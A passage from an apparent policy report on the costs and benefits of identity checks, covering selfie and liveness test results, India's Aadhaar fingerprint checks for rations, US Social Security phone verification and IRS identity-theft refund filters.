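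Dingo's margin was 5.5 percentage points. Its rejection rates for Black participants and for people with the four darkest skin tones on a ten-point scale were both above 21.3%, compared with 15.8% overall. It therefore rejected both groups at least a third more often than participants overall.

A product can pass this test and still treat groups differently. Marmot could have refused 14.9% of one group, which is 42% above its average, and the researchers would still have called it equitable. Marshalkin (2026), whose employer sells identity checks, writes in *Position* that NIST's standard for biometric comparison allows no group an error rate more than 25% above the overall rate. At Marmot, that would be a gap of 2.6 points, which is too small for this study to detect.

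The margins are wide partly because some groups were small, with only 576 participants having the darkest skin tones. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog also had rates close to their upper limits for this group, which makes Dingo look less like an isolated case. A larger sample might have shown that the problem was common, or that the other three high rates were due to chance.

### Which part of the process refuses people

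The GSA results don't separate a rejected licence from a rejected face. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested the parts of the identity check separately at a laboratory in Maryland, in two rounds, the second in 2025. It set a minimum standard and a more demanding goal for each part.

Face matching did best in 2025. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 products met all the minimum standards for comparing a selfie with the portrait on a document. But three refused more than half of genuine matches. Some products failed before comparing any faces because they couldn't extract the portrait from the card.

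The same trial shows why a bank might want a stricter threshold despite the extra false rejections. Impostors demographically similar to the card's owner passed the median product's check 11 times as often as random impostors. A criminal can choose whose card to steal, so testing with random impostors makes a product look safer than it is.

Document checks did much worse. Four of the seven products failed the minimum standard for false rejections and five failed the one for false acceptances, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The product with the fewest false rejections refused 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another refused more than 97% of genuine cards and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine card. It may have been configured badly.

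These results cover identity cards from only Maryland and California. The department had tested cards from more states in its first round, but withheld the error rates to avoid helping fraudsters. An official, Arun Vemury, would say only that they were "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. The secrecy may well have been sensible, but it also kept agencies buying these products from seeing how many honest applicants the products would turn away.

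An active liveness check requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn her head, while a passive one analyses an image she has already taken. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in the first round, active checks accepted genuine users between 41% and 94% of the time, with a median of 85%. The median passive check made no errors, though the worst accepted only 62%. Better security does not always require more effort from the user, since the article also reports that two products of each type stopped every attack.

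The 2025 results are less favourable to passive checks. Eight of the 12 passive products met at least the minimum standard for accepting genuine users, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. Of the six active products, three stopped enough attacks and two accepted enough genuine users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports these figures and describes the following three products.

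| Product in the 2025 trial | Genuine users refused | Attacks accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | Under 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds of processing |
| Idemia (active) | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds for the whole check |
| An anonymous active product | About 6% | 0% | Met the department's goal |

Paravision's product shows that a check can be both quick and fairly secure. But a bank that picked a passive product at random from this trial would probably get one that was easy for customers but let too many attacks through. If the bank later switched to a stricter active product, its customers would spend more time on checks and, in many cases, be refused more often.

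Moderate error rates at each stage add up. If a service wrongly refused 5% of people at the document check, 1% at the face match and 5% at the liveness check, it would turn away about 10.7% of honest users, assuming the errors were independent. These percentages are invented, but the total is close to Marmot's rate. This accumulation helps to explain how a vendor can advertise face matching that is more than 99% accurate while the services that use it turn away one genuine applicant in ten.

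### Poor light, different phones and older users

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine passive liveness products worked in low light and when users had no help from staff. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on three models of phone. They took some in good office light, with a member of staff helping and asking for another picture if necessary. They took others with the same help but in very little light. For a third set, the volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves in good light, and the app took the picture automatically.

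The vendors had set their products to refuse 1% of genuine users. Howard and colleagues counted a product as acceptable if it refused fewer than 3% on all three phones.

| Conditions | Acceptable products | Average refused | Median refused | Estimate for a typical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff help | 7 of 9 | 4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Good light, automatic picture | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2% | 2.8% |
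| Low light, staff help | 1 of 9 | 14% | 4% | 5.4% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few products did very badly. The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between products and phones. In the model, low light multiplies the odds of refusal by about four, so odds of 0.0142 (a 1.4% chance) become about 0.058 (5.4%).

The phone mattered almost as much as the vendor. In low light, one product refused 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A customer refused by that product might reasonably think she had done something wrong, when better light or a different phone could have solved the problem.

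The comparison between staff help and automatic pictures is less well controlled than the one between good and poor light, because the automatic pictures also had warmer lighting and different cropping, and about half of the volunteers took only those pictures. Even so, people at home usually take automatic pictures without help, so laboratory results with an assistant present probably understate how often genuine users are refused.

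Howard and colleagues also describe how these failures can weaken security. Nearly all users are genuine, so most complaints come from them. A company may respond by making its product more lenient for everyone, including impostors in good lighting. Choosing a product that works in the dark from the start would reduce this problem.

In the department's first round, active checks had an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. Paravision, which was promoting a passive product, says the department again found higher error rates among older users on some active products in 2025. Fatima and colleagues found no product whose rate for any age group fell outside the margin around its average. Their results don't rule out a similar gap, because an 11-point difference between two equal groups puts each only 5.5 points from the average, which is within or close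 to the margin for most of their products. Older people may also have been more likely to drop out.

A New Zealand government test produced much lower rates. In BixeLab's *Identity Check Bias Evaluation* (2024), 148 volunteers used the government's Identity Check on phones and laptops. The liveness check refused none of them, and the face match refused 0.7%, or about one person. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be higher. If the liveness check refused 2% of genuine users, there would still be about a 5% chance of no refusals among 148 people.

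New Zealand's process also spared volunteers the hardest step, scanning a document, because it compared each selfie with a passport photograph the government already held. Volunteers could make up to three attempts. Fatima and colleagues likewise suggest that checking against official records could improve the American products. But this helps only people with a usable photograph on file. The New Zealand volunteers also included very few people over 70 and nobody with tā moko, traditional Māori facial tattoos. The face match was somewhat more likely to accept an impostor in place of a Māori or Pasifika person, an error that exposes those users to fraud but does not turn them away. Poor image quality seemed to be part of the reason.

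None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The liveness trials measured resistance to things shown to a camera, such as printed photographs, screens or masks, not to injected deepfakes. Institutions now have reason to add software that looks for injection and synthetic video, and each addition creates another chance of a false alarm. If such software wrongly flagged 2% of genuine users, independently of the other checks, Marmot's overall rate would rise from 10.5% to about 12.3%. The 2% is invented, and the real figure could be far lower.

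### Fingerprint checks for food rations

The volunteers whom Marmot refused lost nothing and didn't find out. To learn what happens when people depend on passing an identity check, economists studied India's public distribution system, which sells subsidised grain through local shops. Its dealers had long stolen some of the grain. In Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, the government tried to reduce the theft by requiring customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint.

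The check used Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. A machine in the shop compared the customer's fingerprint with the Aadhaar record. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) evaluated the change in 132 sub-districts, using a sample representing 15.1 million people. The government introduced the check early in 87 randomly chosen sub-districts and later in the other 45. Because the order was random, differences between the two groups in early 2017 were probably due to the check.

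On average, the check didn't reduce leakage, the gap between the grain the government sent to dealers and the grain households received. The check raised the cost of collecting rations by 17%, and nearly 300,000 people, or about 2% of those represented, lost their rations.

The losses fell on households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. Without the link, the machine had no fingerprint to compare with theirs, so they were refused however clear their fingerprints were, which made them more likely to go hungry. These households also tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste.

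The check saved no grain because it addressed only a small part of the problem. At most 3% of ration cards were fake before the check began, according to the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors in a 2020 article for Ideas for India. A dealer could still authenticate a real customer and then hand over less than her full ration. The government also kept supplying each dealer according to the number of cards registered at the shop, so if a family failed the check, the dealer could keep their grain and the government still paid for it.

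Many people had lost their entitlement before they reached the machine. The state cancelled about 6% of ration cards in the study districts between October 2016 and May 2018, and described cancelled cards as fake. Muralidharan and colleagues found that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, as Drèze and co-authors point out. Officials hadn't told those households that their cards had been cancelled, or why. In one case that became national news, an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died after prolonged hunger in September 2017.

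### When the government adjusted the grain supply

In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain each dealer needed, a policy called reconciliation. If a dealer received 20 kilograms for a customer who didn't collect it, the government could send him 20 kilograms less the following month. Dealers would then have less to gain from turning people away or inventing transactions.

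The government applied the policy to past months as well. According to its records, the average dealer in the early areas should still have had more than 7,700 kilograms of undistributed grain at the end of June. This was roughly a month's supply for a shop with about 300 cards, at five people per card and five kilograms per person. The government therefore told dealers to distribute this grain, but many had already sold some or all of it.

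Supplies to dealers in the early areas fell by about 38% on average. Some dealers found grain to make up part of the difference, while others told customers that none had arrived. Over the four months, households received 49 kilograms less for every 100 kilograms that the government held back. Leakage fell, but Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that another 1.2 to 1.7 million people lost their rations at some point. After complaints from dealers and customers, the state suspended the policy and didn't bring it back until August 2018.

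Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of this harm on how the government managed the transition. Dealers in the 45 later areas had used the machines for only two months, so they had less missing grain on record for the government to recover, and disruption there was less severe. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of starting every dealer with no missing grain on record, and concluded that reconciliation might then have reduced leakage without taking food from customers.

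Drèze and co-authors consider that conclusion very speculative because it extrapolates from noisy data. They also object to how Muralidharan and colleagues presented the results to the public. The randomised part of the study showed no reduction in leakage, yet articles and a tweet about the study credited the Aadhaar requirement with one. The evidence for lower leakage came from comparing the reconciliation period with earlier trends, which is weaker than a randomised comparison because other things may have changed.

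They also object that the reduction in leakage came largely from recovering grain that dealers had taken earlier. The reduction faded within three months, and in the fourth month leakage was higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. Reconciliation also needs complete records of who collected what, which a simpler smartcard could provide. They think the episode supports the conclusion of their 2017 survey of 890 households, that the fingerprint check brought "pain without gain".

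Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation in a reply. Muralidharan had already argued that the fingerprint check was mainly meant to make reconciliation possible, so it would be too early to judge it before reconciliation. The 2025 version of the paper still concludes that corruption fell, at a substantial cost to legitimate beneficiaries, but its abstract attributes the findings to both randomised and natural experiments.

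Drèze and co-authors make the stronger case about how to describe the evidence, because a reduction that lasted a few months and then disappeared is a poor basis for saying that the policy worked. Muralidharan and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the harm wasn't inevitable, since charging dealers for grain they no longer had was a separate decision from installing the machines. Neither side disputes that the check cut off large numbers of genuine people.

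### Letting a person overrule the machine

Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, had used fingerprints with much less harm. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Building State Capacity*, studied the biometric smartcards the state used to pay pensions and wages from a public work scheme. Leakage fell without people losing access to the programmes. One important difference was that officials could manually override the check to pay someone whose fingerprint didn't work or who hadn't yet enrolled.

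Drèze and co-authors instead conclude from Andhra Pradesh that smartcards are better than Aadhaar for the last step of delivering benefits. The comparison can't settle this, because the states differed in both the technology and the rules for exceptions, and one programme paid cash while the other handed out grain. But it is easy to see why an override would help, since a person whose fingerprint fails still gets paid if someone has the authority to pay her.

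Dealers in Jharkhand had sometimes unofficially overridden the identity check. Drèze and co-authors describe a widow whose rough fingers the machine might not recognise. Before reconciliation, a dealer could give her the grain anyway without losing anything. Reconciliation was meant to make dealers more honest, but it also gave him a reason to refuse her, because any rice he handed out unrecorded now reduced his next delivery.

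Banks could create the same problem with a selfie check. Suppose a bank lets branch staff accept customers whose scans fail, but disciplines anyone who accepts an impostor. An employee gets no reward for approving 200 genuine customers but could lose his job for approving one impostor. He will probably stop making exceptions, and the bank can still say it offers a manual route.

AI makes overrides harder to run safely, because an impostor who can't get past the software may use a cloned voice and a forged licence to persuade the employee who can overrule it. The bank could limit this risk by requiring a second employee's approval, or by allowing only small payments until the customer visits a branch. Both precautions would slow down honest users, though less than refusing them outright would.

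The finding that fingerprints alone didn't reduce leakage is weak evidence about whether selfie checks stop AI impersonation. Most of the thieves in Jharkhand were dealers who took grain meant for real customers, and a customer's fingerprint can't show how much rice the dealer then gives her. A bank's identity check, by contrast, is meant to detect impostors. The ways honest people lost out in Jharkhand are more likely to recur at banks. A missing link between records can shut out a bank customer as completely as it shut out a family in Jharkhand, whether or not anyone has tried to impersonate her.

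## A deployed system: US Social Security's telephone checks

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to about 70 million Americans. Until 2025, people could use the phone to claim a pension or change the bank account it was paid into, after answering questions about personal details the agency held. That year the agency tightened its checks on both kinds of call. It found almost no fraud in new claims, but fraud was a real problem in bank account changes.

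### The plan to end phone service, and the retreat

In March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that it would stop changing bank details by phone. People would have to use its website, with two-factor authentication, or prove their identity at a local office. The agency's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) said the change was needed because identifying questions no longer prevented fraud. About 40% of direct deposit fraud, in which a thief has someone's benefit paid into another account, involved a phone call to the agency, it said. According to AARP, which represents older Americans, acting commissioner Leland Dudek told reporters that this kind of fraud cost over $100 million a year.

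The agency also applied the plan to new claims. People could start a claim by phone but couldn't complete it until they proved their identity in person. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Abruptly Eliminating Social Security Phone Services Threatens Access to Benefits*, the agency expected this to send another 75,000 to 85,000 people a week to its offices, or about four million a year. The Center is a left-leaning research group that opposed the plan. After protests from advocates and members of Congress, the agency exempted disability claims, and then dropped the ban on phone claims altogether.

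Supporters of the plan had misquoted its main statistic. An engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, told Fox News that 40% of the calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. Ivanova (2025) points out in *DOGE said 40% of the Social Security Administration’s calls were ‘fraudulent,’* that the agency had said 40% of the fraud involved calls. Even the correct figure doesn't show that the phone was especially risky. The agency later put the share at 42%, and the Economic Policy Institute (2025) notes in *EPI comments regarding the SSA’s identity proofing changes* that the phone would be safer than the other routes if more than 42% of all bank changes happened by phone.

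### Automated screening of phone claims

From 14 April 2025 the Social Security Administration accepted every type of claim by phone but ran software that looked for unusual patterns in the claimant's account. Anyone the software flagged had to visit an office. The agency expected to flag about 70,000 of its 4.5 million phone claims a year, or 1.6%, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025). The agency held claims for three days before processing them, to give the software time to run.

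About a month later, the software had flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims as potentially fraudulent, and only two as having a high probability of fraud. According to an internal document, the checks had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25% and caused a "degradation of public service". Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* reports these figures and the agency's decision to end the three-day hold. The hold ended on 17 May, but the screening continued.

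The two suspicious claims are only those the software found, and it may have missed others. The 110,000 claims were also fewer than a full month's worth, which would be about 375,000 at the agency's yearly rate. This may be partly because the agency had stopped screening disability claims after staff objected, as two employees told Nextgov/FCW. But an official later told AARP that the agency screened all phone claims.

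One employee also said the agency used products from TransUnion, a credit bureau, and Pindrop, which sells voice analysis software, to detect fraud on its phone calls. *New Social Security Data Reveals Musk, DOGE Lied* (2025), from Senator Warren's office, reprints that report. Pindrop's products include tools for detecting synthetic voices, but the employee's remark doesn't establish that the agency used them. The agency's announcement described a search for anomalies in accounts, not in voices.

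It is also hard to tell how much of the delay came from the checks. AARP's *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone* reports that pending claims for retirement benefits, survivor benefits and Medicare rose from 364,277 in September 2024 to 597,022 in April 2025. The three-day hold was in force for only about the last two weeks of that period, so it can't explain most of the rise. Meanwhile, 276,000 more people had filed for retirement benefits than in the same seven months a year earlier, and a new law had made more former government workers eligible.

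The agency was also losing staff. It had restricted hiring in the autumn and planned to cut 7,000 jobs, about 12% of the total. By late April more than 3,000 employees had taken buyouts or early retirement. A local union president told AARP that the holds had added to the backlog, but that the staff shortage was the biggest cause. The 25% slowdown is better evidence against the hold than the backlog is, because the internal document attributed it specifically to the checks. But Nextgov/FCW doesn't explain how the agency separated the checks' effect from other causes.

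### A one-time code for bank changes

The agency kept stricter rules for changes to bank details. From 28 April 2025 callers could make these changes by phone again, but only with a one-time code from their online Social Security account. Anyone without an account had to create one through ID.me or Login.gov, which meant uploading an identity document and taking a selfie. In the government's controlled tests of similar products, the best one had rejected one genuine person in ten.

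The caller now starts by telling an automated system that she wants to change her bank details. The system tells her to get a code online and puts her in a queue for a callback. When an agent rings, she logs in, generates an eight-digit code and reads it out. The code lasts three hours. If it fails twice, or if she has no account, she has to make the change online, through her bank or at an office.

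One member of the public objected that login services text people warnings never to share a code with anyone who calls, while the agency's own staff now call people and ask for one. The agency replied that these are different codes, and that it tells users on screen to give this one only to the agent they are speaking to. That is true, but an impostor who calls a pensioner and asks for "the code" now sounds more like a real official.

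In July 2025 the agency proposed to require the code for four more tasks: changing an address, checking a claim's progress, and requesting a benefit letter or a tax statement. It forecast in its filing that 3.4 million people a year would visit an office rather than use the code. Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security plans new restrictions for its phone line, citing fraud* found little evidence that these tasks carried much risk of fraud.

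An agency spokesperson then told CNN that the code was "completely optional" and wouldn't increase office visits. Luhby reports in *Social Security is making it harder for seniors to do routine tasks* that nothing in the filing indicated this. After discussions with AARP, the agency submitted an amended version, dated 31 July, that did make the code optional. In it, the agency also said that it had already removed the requirement for bank changes. But staff instructions still told employees to ask for the code, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA said it removed strict ID requirements on its phone line* (2025). The president of a union that represents field office staff said that the agency changed its mind daily.

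The Social Security Administration's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (March 2026) settled that callers need the code only to change bank details. This still appears to be the rule in late 2026. The notice also forecasts what will happen to callers in a year.

| Outcome for someone changing bank details | People a year | Minutes each, including waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the code successfully | 528,626 | 11 |
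| Tries the code and fails | 26,343 | 10 |
| Drops out and uses another method | 2,084,532 | 32 |

In 2025 the agency expected about half of callers to use the code. It now expects only one in five to use it successfully, and early results fit the lower figure. Callers used the code successfully about 24,000 times in its first seven weeks, about a fifth of the roughly 120,000 bank changes the agency's national phone line would have handled in that time at its October 2024 rate.

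People in "dire need" who can neither use the code nor travel, such as some nursing home residents, can answer the old security questions instead if a manager approves. The Social Security Administration expects to grant about 89,000 of these exceptions a year, according to its *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*. Andhra Pradesh's manual override for failed fingerprints served a similar purpose.

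A law signed in October 2026 doesn't remove the code, but it should help people whose Social Security numbers have already been compromised. It requires the agency to give each of them a single point of contact, Bracken (2026) reports in *SSA to tighten up service to identity theft victims under new law*.

### What the agency said about AI

The Social Security Administration didn't give AI as the reason for any of these checks. In *What to Know about Proving Your Identity* (2025), it blamed criminals who used personal information, "often found on the dark web", to get past its security questions. The March 2026 notice gives much the same explanation.

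This kind of fraud doesn't require a cloned voice, because the agents didn't compare callers with a stored recording. Anyone with the right answers could pass. AI might help a criminal sound older or make more calls, but the case is more useful as a guide to how checks adopted in response to AI could burden honest users than as an example of a burden caused by AI. The replacement is more exposed to AI than the old questions were. An impostor who can get a forged licence and a deepfake selfie past the online check can open an account in someone else's name and generate a valid code.

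### How long the trips would take

Before the July plan became optional, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Plans to Force Millions More Seniors and People With Disabilities* estimated how much travel time both sets of restrictions would require. It added the 3.4 million office visits forecast in July to the 1.9 million that the agency had forecast for bank changes in April. It estimated driving times from the Center's earlier work on how far older people live from their nearest office. The 5.3 million visits would take nearly three million hours of travel a year, or about 34 minutes per round trip.

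The driving times assume no traffic. The estimate also leaves out time spent waiting, second trips to bring a missing document, and the time of relatives who drive them. More than six million older Americans don't drive, and nearly eight million have a condition that makes travel difficult. Distances also vary widely. In North Dakota, 13,000 older people face a round trip of more than 180 miles to their nearest office.

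In an earlier comment on the April rules for bank changes, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) put the average round trip at 45 minutes. At that length, 5.3 million visits would take about four million hours rather than three million. The Center didn't reconcile the two figures.

Other assumptions make the estimate too high. It counts every visit as a separate trip and everyone who declines the code as an office visitor, although some will use the website or ask their bank to make the change. The two forecasts may also overlap. The Social Security Administration's *mySocial Security* (2025), the record of the amended July filing, shows total responses rising by only 1.6 million a year, from 5.8 million to 7.4 million. If all 3.4 million visits had been new, the total should have risen by more, unless the agency had also reduced its forecast for bank changes. The 3.4 million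 visits also depended on a requirement that the agency withdrew.

The agency values the time that callers will spend on bank changes at $28.5 million a year, using $23.47 an hour. This includes a 23-minute wait for people who drop out, but no travel time. The Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for my Social Security* says the agency leaves travel out because a different filing already counts it. The Center replies that people who used to make these changes by phone didn't travel, so no earlier filing could have counted their journeys. The Center is right that the total should include travel. If all 2.08 million drop-outs made a 45-minute round trip, it would add about $36.7 million, more than doubling the agency's figure.

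### The evidence of fraud in bank changes

In the first weeks of its new controls, between 29 March and 26 April 2025, the Social Security Administration flagged about 20,000 Social Security numbers for which someone had requested a bank change by phone and failed a security measure. Up to 72% of these people didn't resubmit the request, which a spokesperson called a strong sign that many attempts weren't legitimate. The agency estimated that it had avoided $19.9 million in losses.

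The spokesperson didn't explain how the agency calculated the savings. If 72% of 20,000 people didn't try again, the savings come to about $1,380 for each person who gave up, roughly one monthly benefit payment. The agency may therefore have counted each of them as a prevented theft of one month's benefit. Some were probably honest people who couldn't pass the new check or decided to keep their old bank account.

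The total is also hard to reconcile with the agency's other figures. Savings of $19.9 million in 29 days amount to about $250 million a year, but Dudek had put all direct deposit fraud at just over $100 million, of which only about 40% involved the phone. Criminals may have made more attempts than usual that month, or many attempts may previously have failed. Still, the new controls are unlikely to have saved so much more than thieves had been taking.

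The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025) provides a better estimate. Auditors looked at changes to bank details made through the national phone line from October to December 2023. They found 3,109 people who had reported a missing payment after their details were changed, and whose details were then changed again. From a random sample of 200, they estimated that thieves had diverted $2.2 million in payments from about 1,197 people. As of April 2025, the agency had yet to recover about $2 million of that.

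In one case, someone changed a Nebraska woman's bank details and replaced her address with one in North Carolina. The agency mailed its notice of the change to the new address, so she never saw it. In another, a man lost a $1,343 payment in November 2023, and the agency put a fraud block on his record that was supposed to alert staff. The following May, someone changed his bank details again and took another $1,386. The agency replaced both payments. Of the 82 victims in the sample, 19 still hadn't received replacement payments by April 2025.

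The auditors also listened to recordings of 225 calls from October 2024. In 77 of them (34%), staff hadn't followed the rules for verifying the caller. Enforcing the old rules might have prevented some fraud without asking anything new of honest callers, though it wouldn't have stopped a thief who knew all the answers.

### Why claims and bank changes gave such different results

The audit allows a rough comparison of base rates of fraud. The national line changed bank details for 74,916 people in October 2024. If it handled the same number each month in late 2023, about one in 190 of those changes (0.53%) was fraudulent. The software found suspected fraud in one in 55,000 phone claims.

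A thief can profit sooner by changing the bank details for an existing benefit than by making a new claim, because a single successful call can divert the next payment. To steal through a new claim, an impostor has to find someone who is entitled to a benefit but hasn't claimed it, and then keep up the pretence while the agency asks for further information. Several people who commented on the agency's plans made this point about employment and medical records.

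The contrast is also partly due to how the agency counted. For new claims, it reported only those with a high probability of fraud, whereas for bank changes it treated giving up as a sign of fraud. Under the stricter standard, the number of suspected frauds among bank changes would almost certainly have been far below 20,000.

### Whether each check was worth its cost

For the three-day hold, suppose both suspicious claims were fraudulent and each would have cost $24,000, or $2,000 a month for a year. Stopping them would have saved $48,000. The hold delayed 110,000 claims by a total of 330,000 days, so it was worthwhile only if a day's delay cost an honest claimant less than about 15 cents. A day's delay almost certainly cost more than that, especially for people who had already stopped work.

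It is less clear whether screening without the hold was worthwhile. If the software flagged 1% of claimants, about 1,100 people had to visit an office. At 76 minutes each for travel, waiting and the check itself, their time was worth about $33,000 at the agency's hourly rate. That is less than the $48,000 saved, but the $33,000 excludes the cost of the software and any delay to flagged claims. Appointments took an average of 35 days that summer, so the delay could easily outweigh the difference.

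Among 1,000 callers asking to change their bank details, the audit's base rate implies 5.3 impostors, each of whom would divert about $1,850. With an illustrative $500 added for each victim's trouble, the fraud totals about $12,500. With the code, about 790 callers drop out. Each one who then visits an office spends 77 minutes, instead of an assumed 11 on the old phone call, and the extra time is worth about $26. If all 790 went, they would lose about $20,400 worth of time. Assuming the code stops all the fraud, it prevents more loss than it causes only if fewer than 61% of the 790 visit an office.

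| Assumptions | The code pays if the share of drop-outs who visit an office is below |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 61% |
| The code stops only half the fraud, or half moves elsewhere | 31% |
| Each visit costs $50 instead of $26 | 32% |
| Fraud is twice as common as in the audit | Any share |

The agency hasn't published the share of drop-outs who visit an office. It forecast in its replies to public comments that all of them would, but the March 2026 notice says only that they will "use an alternate method". People who use the bank route need neither the code nor the trip, but Biometric Update reports that not every bank offers it. These sums also leave out the agency's own costs, which it estimated at about $14.5 million a year after correcting an initial estimate of $1.17 billion.

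The Center concluded that the burdens far outweigh the benefits, but its comparison was unfair to the agency, and a like-for-like comparison is much closer. The Center compared a million hours of travel with savings of $2 million a year, but $2 million was the unrecovered loss from only three months. Its travel figure also covered all bank changes by phone, while the audit covered only the national line and left out some benefits.

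The agency has admitted it did no cost-benefit analysis. It says bank change fraud rose sharply in 2023 and 2024 and is now at an "all-time low". If so, the code may have prevented more fraud than the audit suggests. But the agency introduced other controls at about the same time and credits them all with the fall, so the code's share is unknown.

Warnings about office waits don't seem to have come true either. Critics expected longer queues when the agency moved about 1,000 field office employees to its phone line in July 2025, but by its own figures the average office wait fell by nearly 30% between the 2024 and 2025 financial years and was 23 minutes in February 2026. People changing bank details don't need an appointment, though advocates said offices had turned clients away for not having one.

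### Who gives up when an office is far away

The average cost of $26 a visit leaves out people who can't make the trip. The best evidence about them comes from Deshpande and Li's study of field office closures, after which disability applications fell by 10% and the number of recipients by 16%. Taken at face value, those figures imply that the people deterred from applying were 1.6 times as likely to qualify as applicants in general. If half of all applicants would normally have succeeded, so would about 80% of those deterred. Some of the fall in recipients may instead have come from people who applied without help and were wrongly refused.

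These findings apply most directly to the original March plan, which would have forced many claimants to travel before they received anything. They apply less well to the code, because someone who gives up on changing her bank details still gets her pension in the old account. That may be only a nuisance if she can still use the account. But people often change banks because a spouse has died, they have moved to live near a carer, or a thief has got into their account. If the old account has closed, or someone else controls it, she can lose access to the money until she finds a way to reach an office.

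## Deployed systems in tax, unemployment benefits and student aid

Social Security's three-day hold delayed 110,000 phone claims, and its software found two that were very likely fraudulent. Impostors have stolen much more from tax refunds, unemployment benefits and student aid, so checks in those programmes have more fraud to prevent. The checks can still delay many honest people for each impostor they stop.

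### How the IRS holds a refund

A thief who knows someone's name and Social Security number can file a tax return in that person's name, invent some income and ask for the refund to go to the thief's own account. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tries to catch these returns before it pays the refunds. In the 2025 filing season it used 76 filters to look for signs of identity theft, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS.

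When a filter selects a return, the IRS usually holds the refund and compares the return with its other records. If those records are enough to clear the return, it releases the refund without contacting the taxpayer. Otherwise it sends her a letter asking her to prove her identity and confirm the information on the return. Most taxpayers do this online, and the rest do it by phone, by mail or at an IRS office.

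The IRS sends only one letter asking a taxpayer to verify her identity, according to the *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers and reports on their problems. A taxpayer who has moved may never see the letter, and her refund stays frozen. Her refund may still be delayed after she passes the identity check, because other filters then look for false claims about income or tax already paid.

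As with the Social Security frauds, a thief doesn't need AI for this, though it could help him write many plausible returns quickly. The filters are useful mainly as an example of what happens when an agency screens a huge number of honest people to catch a fairly small number of impostors.

### Genuine returns, confirmed thefts and the rest

In 2024 the IRS's identity theft filters selected 4.4 million tax returns, or 2.7% of the 163.5 million filed. By the end of the year, the IRS had confirmed 185,000 of the selected returns as identity theft, while 2.4 million were legitimate, about 13 for each confirmed theft.

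That leaves about 1.8 million returns in neither group. Many probably came from thieves, who have little reason to answer a letter asking them to prove who they are. Others must have come from honest people who missed the letter or couldn't pass the check. The filters held 1.2 honest taxpayers per impostor if all 1.8 million returns were fraudulent, and 23 if all were genuine.

The table compares that year with the two latest filing seasons, using figures from TIGTA and the National Taxpayer Advocate.

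| | 2024, full year | 2025, to mid-April | 2026, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns selected | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.6 million |
| Genuine | 2.4 million | 761,000 | 1,156,000 |
| Confirmed identity theft | 185,000 | 68,000 | 59,000 |
| Neither | 1.8 million | 1.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Fraudulent refunds stopped | $4.2 billion | $624 million | $565 million |
| Genuine returns per confirmed theft | 13 | 11 | 20 |

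The ratio's rise from 11 to 20 makes 2026 look worse than it was. The IRS used its own records to release 269,000 genuine returns that season, up from 24,000 the year before, so those taxpayers didn't have to do anything. If we count only people who had to prove their identity, the ratio rose from 11 to 15.

The money saved is also uncertain. The 2024 total works out at about $22,700 per confirmed theft, but the 2026 season's total works out at $9,600. TIGTA (2026) reported in an interim review that the IRS had stopped $138.5 million from about 19,000 thefts by 26 February 2026, or $7,300 each. The averages may differ because the largest claims take longest to confirm, or because the annual figure includes money from returns that the IRS hadn't yet confirmed as theft.

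The filters have become somewhat more accurate. Genuine returns made up an average of 59% of selections from 2018 to 2022, and 52% in 2024. But applying filters to more returns can quickly flag more honest people. TIGTA reports that the IRS noticed more fraud among returns with a particular feature, which TIGTA does not disclose, and stopped exempting them from some of the filters. Selections of these returns rose from 78,000 in 2023 to 263,000 in 2024, and the genuine share of these selections rose from 22% to 50%.

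By those percentages, the IRS held about 114,000 more genuine returns and 71,000 more that it hadn't found to be genuine. That is about 1.6 genuine returns for each doubtful one, compared with about 0.3 in the original selections. The change may still have been worthwhile, but an agency that looked only at the average for all 263,000 returns, which was one to one, would underestimate how many honest people its latest change had affected.

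### How long taxpayers wait and what it costs them

For returns from 2023 and 2024, the IRS took an average of 13 days to process a return after the taxpayer had proved their identity. TIGTA didn't measure how long taxpayers took to prove their identity, which is probably the worst part for anyone who needs to do it by phone. In the 2026 season, the identity verification line received 2.4 million calls, and staff answered 19% of them after an average wait of 20 minutes. Many of the calls were presumably repeat attempts.

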